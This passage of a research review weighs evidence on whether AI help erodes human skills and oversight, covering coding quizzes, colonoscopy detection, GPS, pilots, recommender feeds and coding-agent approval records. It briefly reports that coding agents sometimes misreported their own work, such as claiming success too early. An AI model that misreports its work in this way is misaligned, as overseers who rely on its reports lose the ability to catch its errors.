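The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than to 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Trio was new to everyone, so this too is a failure to learn rather than a loss of existing skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, as saying that such people are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

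The gap was widest on *debugging*, which means finding out what is wrong with code and why. Of the results in these experiments, this one is closest to oversight, because people who review AI-written code need this ability. Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that people without AI got more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and with 26 people in each group, the measured gap could easily be imprecise. The quiz also didn't test whether people could find errors deliberately planted in AI output, and a real reviewer could run the code or ask another AI to look at it.

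How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. Four developers who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the figures alone are weak evidence. But they fit the results from Bastani and colleagues, who randomly assigned students to use the tutor.

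Shen and Tamkin also struggled to keep participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. For the main trial, they switched to another platform and watched screen recordings. Liu and colleagues recruited online too, and asked participants not to use outside help. If some of their control group secretly used AI throughout, the gap between the groups after the AI was withdrawn would look larger than it was.

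### Customer-support staff who kept what they had learned

The main evidence on the other side is a study, described by Tsipursky, of 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. The tool helped agents resolve 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers used these outages to test how agents performed without it. In outages about a month after agents received the tool, they handled chats barely faster than before they had it. After three months with the tool, they were clearly faster even while it was down. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before agents had the tool. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month kept this benefit during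 outages, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement.

This is nearly the opposite of the result with fractions, where the people who relied on the AI most did worst. Tsipursky's explanation is that a support agent can revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and apply the lesson to the next chat, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly varying the feedback.

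The studies also differ in how well people were taught without AI. Liu and colleagues showed their control group the correct solution after every mistake, which is good teaching. The support agents normally got a short weekly coaching session, in which a manager might just tell them to work faster. The AI's suggestions, which drew on the chats of the company's best agents, may have been the best instruction available. Whether AI help leaves people more or less skilled therefore depends partly on how much they would have learned without it.

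The outages weren't a randomized experiment, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted during the outages, so they can't say whether agents solved the problems equally well. Their main analysis of the outages also grouped agents by how closely they had followed the AI rather than by experience. The idea that inexperienced staff in particular kept their new skills rests mostly on other findings. For example, less skilled agents changed their writing the most after getting the tool and began to write more like their stronger colleagues.

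Working faster without the tool also doesn't show that agents can notice when it is wrong. The most skilled agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly with the tool, yet they followed its suggestions more and more often, and this increase was as fast as other agents'. They were presumably best able to see that a suggestion was worse than their own reply, so their growing compliance looks like complacency. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, likewise found that AI help disrupted the work of top agents. The help improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the problems.

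### Advice designed to teach

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard tried to build an AI adviser that would leave people more skilled. They asked people to choose between two sets of exercises for fictitious characters with different needs and goals. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or the same recommendation and explanation only if the person asked.

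The system learned from the answers of 142 earlier participants when to use each kind of help. The researchers trained one version to maximise correct answers while the AI was helping, and another to maximise correct answers on later questions without it. They compared both with the usual approach of always showing a recommendation and an explanation.

In the first experiment, 316 people answered six questions alone, then 21 with the system, then six more alone. The AI's underlying recommendation was wrong on six of the 21. The table separates people by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

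| Help designed for | Correct with AI, high need | Correct with AI, low need | Correct alone afterwards, high need | Correct alone afterwards, low need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate accuracy | 75% | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Neither (always recommends) | 67% | 65% | 63% | 64% |

Among people with a low need for cognition, the learning version led to better unaided answers than the accuracy version, but no better than always showing a recommendation. Among people with a high need for cognition, the kind of help made no detectable difference to unaided answers. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the learning version had no significant advantage over the accuracy version in either group.

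The accuracy version did reliably improve people's answers while they had the AI, but the researchers gave it information that real systems lack: whether each of the AI's recommendations was correct. It could therefore learn to hide the wrong ones. Neither experiment included a group that practised without AI, so they can't show whether any of this help taught people more or less than working alone would have. They are evidence that teaching through advice is difficult, but they provide little evidence about deskilling.

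The second experiment also gives reason to doubt that a more skilled user will be a better supervisor. People with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw explanations without recommendations. They later got about two thirds of the unaided questions right, compared with less than 60% for people who had always seen recommendations. But during the assisted part, explanations alone misled them on 76% of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 59% for explanations with recommendations. Perhaps people find a wrong conclusion more convincing when they have reached it themselves. In the first experiment, how much people learned was almost unrelated to how often the AI's errors misled them.

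In the four-step claim, missing errors and losing unaided skill both suggest worse supervision. These results suggest that changing the AI's design can reduce one problem while worsening the other. Other ways of explaining advice might avoid this trade-off. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a related exercise-choice experiment in which some explanations addressed the mistake a person was likely to make.

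### From fractions to everyday choices

Choosing exercises is about as close as these experiments come to an everyday recommendation. Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues on everyday writing. AI improved people's Facebook posts, welcome emails and similar texts, but the improvement didn't last when they went on to work alone. Failing to learn from the AI is a milder result than being left worse off by it. Longer-lasting harm is possible, at least in education. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse on a later test.

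Such results should apply more to an everyday choice the more people would learn from making it themselves. A driver who finds the way without an app gets immediate feedback from every wrong turn, much like the fraction solvers who saw the correct solution after a mistake. Someone who reorders their own washing powder learns almost nothing beyond the price. Delegating navigation should therefore weaken people's skills more than delegating routine shopping.

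For choices of taste, such as films, researchers could reuse the measure of persistence. After a few weeks of automatic suggestions, they could turn the suggestions off and record how long people browse before they settle for something or give up, and whether, the next day, they still like what they chose.

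## Field studies of unaided skill after routine use

Researchers studying how months or years of routine AI use affect unaided skill have to observe people at their ordinary work, where they can seldom assign AI use at random. Much of the field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. The AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

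Colonoscopy suits this question because clinics already record a measure of skill, the *adenoma detection rate*, which is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Supervising the AI also depends on unaided skill more directly than usual, because when the AI fails to mark a polyp, the doctor can catch the error only by seeing the polyp without help.

### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

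*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI was automatically on for some days and off for others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

In the three months before they got the AI, these doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after they got it, they found one in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without it (22.4%). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

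The procedures done *with* AI in the same three months make this result harder to interpret. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, also less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

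The mix of patients probably changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, although the periods were about equally long. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination for more than a third of patients.

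The heavier caseload could also have made doctors hurry. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers this gap important because inspection time can strongly affect detection. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the Budzyń paper whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random.

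The fall was also very uneven. Detection fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 male doctors, which could easily be due to chance, and by 15.1 points among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%. It also fell most at the two clinics with the highest starting rates. Doctors who have an unusually good three months tend to have a more ordinary three months next, with or without AI. This *regression to the mean* could explain why detection fell most at those two clinics, but it explains less well why detection fell at all four.

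Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and these are the ones most likely to become cancer. They found eight cancers in the second period and six in the first. The drop in detection may therefore have been mainly in small growths that matter less. But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed even a large change in how often doctors found them.

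Lenharo presents the Polish result as evidence of how quickly AI can erode human abilities, but also quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, as saying that more studies are needed to confirm it. Mori also worked on the next study, which had a different result.

### Thirteen Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger.

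The table shows both studies' odds ratios for unaided procedures after AI was introduced compared with before. All are unadjusted for differences between patients, because Pedersen and colleagues give only unadjusted figures for this comparison.

| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Finding that counts | Any adenoma or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
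| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the AI as before it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but apparently kept almost none of that gain afterwards, though they didn't get measurably worse either. Their detection rate was 31.9% at the start and 36.3% afterwards, but most of that rise came from a change in how many procedures each doctor did. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, so the better detectors counted for more in the later figure. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%.

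That could still hide a failure to learn, because an average of about 17 months passed between the inexperienced doctors' first and last phases, and people early in a career might be expected to improve in that time. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, so they can't tell whether such doctors would have improved. But they cite research in which trainees' detection stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so the doctors in this study may already have levelled off.

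### Why the two studies may differ

Part of the difference may be chance. The intervals for the experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.90. If AI had the same true effect in both countries, two studies of this size would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. An odds ratio of 0.8 is consistent with both sets of results, and would take a doctor from finding something in 28% of patients to about 24%. The Norwegian study therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for the doctors it covered, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

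The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian one excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so a doctor who had become less careful about tiny adenomas would have a lower score in Poland but the same score in Norway. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which the gains from AI were concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, so doctors might start relying on AI to find those. That would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

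The studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures in the same weeks as their AI-assisted ones, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI was no longer available. For the experienced Norwegians, the average gap between the two phases was about four months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once people stop using the AI.

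If so, it would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was marking polyps, and another in which people detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

The amount of exposure also suggests that attention, rather than lost practice, explains the Polish result. The Polish analysis includes about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic as a familiarisation period. The experienced Norwegians did about 181 each. If AI weakened skill by replacing practice, the Norwegians should have lost more skill, unless they recovered in the following months. It's also hard to see how a few dozen assisted procedures could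 undo 28 years of practice.

The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study may never have relied on the AI. They detected no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore an AI's recommendations still do the whole task themselves, so there is no reason to expect their skill to decline.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, in which doctors may have moved their attention from scanning each frame to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This "skill reallocation" would be harmless as long as clinics preserved the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. But better exposure should have raised detection on the days with AI, and detection on those days was below its old level. The letter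 also advises clinics to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with the AI off, advice that holds under any of these explanations.

### Longer use, and doctors who trained with AI

A Japanese study tests the idea that alternating between working with and without AI causes the problem. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre and followed its doctors for three years. After matching patients with similar characteristics, they compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained or improved them, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

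These doctors apparently did not become dependent on AI over three years. But they may also have improved for other reasons in that time, which could conceal some harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, treats the result as reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports from the same data that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter attributes this to the boxes drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a serious failure of oversight that the overall detection rate would not reveal. However, patients were not assigned at random, so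 more of the people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned endoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided procedures after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully.

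The interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, overstates the precision because it treats the 6,000 patients as independent, when the comparison is between three doctors and three others. In Norway, inexperienced doctors' individual rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46%. With that much variation, one naturally careful doctor in the AI group could produce much of a five-point gap.

### A trial that would settle the question

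Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. These would remove many of the doubts about patients and timing. Their weakness is that if using AI does lasting damage to doctors' skills, those who use it first will still be affected when they work without AI.

A more reliable design would randomly assign clinics to start using AI now or in a year. Doctors at the first group of clinics would have regular days without AI for six months, then work entirely without it for another three months. Researchers would record inspection times and count both small adenomas and large polyps. They could also have every doctor search the same recorded videos at the start, middle and end of the study, so that a change in patients could not affect the result.

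The possible explanations would then predict different results:

| Explanation | Clinics with AI, on days without it | The same clinics, months after removal | Clinics still waiting for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Detection falls | Depends on the patients | Detection falls too |
| Lapse of attention | Detection falls | Recovers quickly | No change |
| Lost skill | Detection falls | Recovers slowly, with practice | No change |

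Such a trial would need about 1,900 unaided procedures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 24%, and more in practice because procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The Polish study had 795 unaided procedures before the AI was introduced and 648 afterward.

Even clear findings about these doctors would apply only partly to everyday life. Their searches have a definite right answer, clinics record their results, and a miss can be fatal. People who follow an app's suggestions have less reason to maintain their skills, but most also have much less skill to lose.

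### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

The everyday skill researchers have studied most in this way is navigating without GPS. The evidence that technology has already eroded this skill is weaker than Lenharo's article suggests by using it as an example.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Drivers with more lifetime experience of GPS were worse at remembering where things were and how places fitted together when they had to find their own way. But this part of the study compares different people at one time, so it can't show whether GPS use weakened spatial memory or people who get lost easily used GPS more.

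Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more over that period had declined more. This is better evidence of cause because it compares each driver with their own earlier performance. Dahmani and Bohbot also report that the heavier users' GPS use did not stem from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction.

With only thirteen people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and even that would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.85. A study this small can therefore detect only strong relationships, and tends to exaggerate the ones it does detect. The drivers also weren't assigned to use more or less GPS. Someone who moved to a new city, fell ill or began to drive less might both use GPS more and do worse on the test.

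Later reviews mostly confirm the correlation without settling its cause. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that people who used GPS more knew less about their surroundings and had a poorer sense of direction. They found no clear relationship with *wayfinding*, or getting to a destination. The correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* describes the links as very weak, and reports that Miola and colleagues think people with a weaker internal sense of space may be more inclined to rely on a device.

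*How is GPS used?* lists other factors associated with dependence on GPS, including anxiety about getting lost, less interest in exploring, and lower scores on tests of mental rotation, which is the ability to imagine an object turned around. Some researchers think GPS use weakens these abilities. But people also use mental rotation outside navigation, so it seems at least as likely that people who are poor at it choose to rely on GPS. Both could be true, since a person who starts with a slight weakness could make it worse by avoiding practice.

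Researchers could separate these explanations by recruiting people who have just moved to a city and asking a random half to plan their familiar trips without an app. After six months, both groups could draw a map from memory and then follow an app set to take a needless detour. The maps would show whether constant guidance had kept people from learning the city, and their responses to the detour would show whether that made them worse at supervising the app.

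If Miola and colleagues' pattern holds, GPS may leave wayfinding, the skill people would notice losing, mostly intact while weakening the knowledge of their surroundings that they need to check the app.

### Airline pilots without their automation

A study of airline pilots found a similar split. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded them on routine flights and on flights where something went wrong.

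The pilots' skills in flying by hand and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

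Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they can't show how good the pilots used to be at these tasks. The mental tasks may just be harder than hand-flying. Hand-flying skills can also decline. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 aviation study as showing that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

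The pattern still matters for supervision, because the weaker skills are the ones a supervisor uses. A pilot monitoring an autopilot must know where the aircraft should be, notice when it is somewhere else and work out which instrument to trust, but rarely needs handling skills. An examiner who tested only hand-flying might pass a pilot who could no longer monitor well. The American rule on recent takeoffs and landings has a similar limitation, since it mostly maintains the handling skills that the pilots studied had retained best.

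The pilots rarely practised hand-flying but still did it well, so lack of practice alone did not determine which skills suffered. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep the mental skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies, for instance by keeping track of the aircraft's position in their heads. A driver can do much the same by guessing each turn before the navigation app announces it.

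## Usage records from recommendation platforms and AI agents

Most of the field studies above measured a few dozen people or fewer. Streaming services and AI companies record what millions of people accept, skip, refuse and interrupt during ordinary use. A log entry shows whether someone accepted a recommendation, but not what they noticed or could have done alone.

### How much viewing starts with a recommendation

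Netflix's recommendations reportedly account for about 80% of viewing on the service. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, apply that share to the roughly 97 billion hours watched in the first half of 2026, but the 80% comes from a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. It is also weaker evidence of dependence than it seems, because Aridor and colleagues count every title on the personalised homepage as a recommendation. That definition does not distinguish a subscriber who had already decided on a film and found it there from one who took the first suggestion.

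A better measure of dependence is how much less people would watch if the recommendations got worse. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate by Zielnicki and colleagues that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days people watch something by 4%. People would apparently still do most of their viewing with a much worse recommender. But this estimate comes from a model of viewers' choices, and the old algorithm is still a recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) also models random recommendations, which are closer to leaving people to find their own films.

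Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, analysed an experiment run on 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group had a frozen version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. With the improving version, the share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%. People therefore rely on a recommender slightly more as it gets better. This could be sensible delegation, but it is also how skill loss begins in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

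As viewing increased, people watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter), but these made up a slightly smaller share of everything they started. The share of titles they rated positively also fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

### Whether recommendations narrow people's choices

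In the Netflix experiment, better recommendations broadened what people watched. The average subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles, and viewing across all titles became 1.2% less concentrated on a standard index. Viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with hardly any change for the most obscure ones. This range matters for supervision because viewers who watch a narrower set of titles may lose the knowledge of alternatives that they need to judge the recommender.

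Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title. Better algorithms can make that prediction with less data, but the most obscure titles still have too little. The experiment's result conflicts with part of the simulation described earlier, in which feedback made demand across all shoppers more concentrated. However, the experiment compared two versions of a mature recommender for only two months, so it can't show how years of recommendations have changed people's tastes. People who play more titles also aren't necessarily watching more kinds of film, since the titles could all be thrillers.

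People can also narrow their own choices. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendations, the largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of the articles people clicked. Part of this gap comes from sparse data, because someone who clicks on two articles can't cover many categories. Among readers with enough data for a fair comparison, the gap was about 7 percentage points. These readers chose selectively from the recommendations, and their narrow reading isn't by itself evidence that the recommender narrowed it.

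### "Not interested" and other ways to object

Video feed users come closest to overriding the AI when they press a button such as "Not interested", and most hardly ever do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses records from about 7,600 users of a video platform. About 60% of them had reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% had reported fewer than one in 100.

People may seldom object to recommendations because they like them, but some don't know they can object. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44% of people surveyed did not know YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Yet in the study's audit, using the button removed an average of 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage.

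*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit of TikTok's mobile app. The researchers created automated accounts that watched videos on one topic, then copied those accounts' viewing histories to new accounts. The new accounts started out alike, so later differences between their feeds mostly reflected how each one behaved afterward.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. The share fell to 16% for accounts that skipped them and to 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested", which was about the level for an account with no history. Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests across three topics. Marking videos "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping them in ten tests and about equally well in the other five.

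Some of the accounts later went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the topic then took up significantly more of the feed than it did for accounts that were still objecting.

| Topic | Share of feed with no history | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
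| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is sometimes what the user wants, since someone who takes up cooking again probably wants the videos back. But a person trying to give up betting might want their earlier objection to hold even in a week when they give in and watch. The app couldn't distinguish these two people by their viewing, and in a third of the tests the new viewing outweighed the explicit objection.

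Real users may have less success than these accounts, which objected to every video on the topic and did nothing else that might give the algorithm conflicting signals. The button is also easy to miss because people have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it. In the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants mentioned using "Not interested" more often than any other control, but two said they often had to use it several times before similar posts became much rarer.

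The same interviews revealed nine ways people deliberately steer a feed through ordinary behaviour instead of using a button. This steering is hard to distinguish from normal use in platform records, so counts of button presses understate how much people supervise their feeds. Skipping, for example, had a real effect in the TikTok results, but it works only while someone is paying attention.

### Coding agents and their experienced users

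Records from coding agents show how people's supervision changes as they gain experience, which these studies of recommenders don't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

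Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. If that is right, experienced users supervise about as much as before but use their attention better, as the division-of-labour theory of delegation predicts.

The other reading is that experienced users check less. Each automatically approved session removes many chances to refuse something, and more than nine in ten of their turns still run without interruption. The Decoder's news article on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stresses that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

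The rise in interruptions also means less if experienced users' turns are longer. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions per turn for a new user and 20 for an experienced one. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt once per 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% would do so once per 222, slightly less often for the same amount of work. These action counts are invented, but experienced users may well give the agent longer tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the increase.

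Many interruptions happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. When Anthropic had its AI classify 500,000 interruptions, it attributed 32% to users providing missing context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone.

The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The analysis included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so these people had averaged at least about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked it had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

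*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents. It found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, which supports Anthropic's interpretation. But developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report adding safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. These are self-reports, which may be too flattering.

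Experienced users therefore seem to check fewer steps but still watch the general direction of the work. Neither the records nor the survey shows that this monitoring makes up for the missing checks.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An improving agent needs fewer corrections, so a fall in corrections doesn't by itself mean people have become careless.

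### Errors that nobody objects to

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records independently of the AI companies, from open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. The data cover almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and corrected it or reported a failure afterwards in about 46%. The interruption rate stayed stable over the eight months covered. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, which compares people with different amounts of experience, not different months.

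Over the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote some of the final code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better suited to the task, or the developers may have examined it less.

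Security checks provide some evidence of less scrutiny. Automated scans found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in jointly written code. Yet developers objected about equally often in both kinds of session, so how often people object is a poor guide to how many errors they let through. The projects may also have differed, since a developer who lets an agent write everything may be making a quick prototype where security hardly matters.

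Records of objections are also misleading because they omit errors that developers overlook or fix by hand without comment. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation.

Tang and colleagues report that problems became less frequent over time. Agents certainly improved, which could explain the decline, but the same trend would appear if developers had stopped noticing errors. In a growing share of the remaining problems, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Inattentive supervisors would find these errors particularly hard to catch, because they often read only the agent's report.

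These records can't show whether anyone's skill changed, because they contain no regular measure of what the developer could do without the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI to rate users' expertise from about 400,000 sessions. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. This suggests that knowledge of the task helps people rescue a failing agent. But the ratings depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they tended to correct it, so supervising well would itself have raised a user's rating. The comparison also doesn't show whether experts were losing expertise as they delegated.

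### Permission requests and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about Anthropic's spring announcements, gives an earlier rate of 93%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the requests switched off.

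A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserved refusal, a perfect supervisor would approve 97%. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only about one of the 30 bad ones. Better agents would also make fewer bad requests, which could explain some of the fall in refusals.

When the agent presented a plan instead, users rejected it 39% of the time, so people who approve nearly every request are still willing to reject some things. Plans may deserve rejection more often, because the agent may have misunderstood what the user wants, while a single step is usually harmless. Users also see plans less often, and plans concern things they care about, such as what the software should do. In the June study, Anthropic's AI classifier attributed to users about 70% of decisions about what to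 do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Both findings are consistent with people delegating routine work and keeping control of the goals, although a dangerous action can be hidden in the routine work.

### A planted request and 1,053 testers

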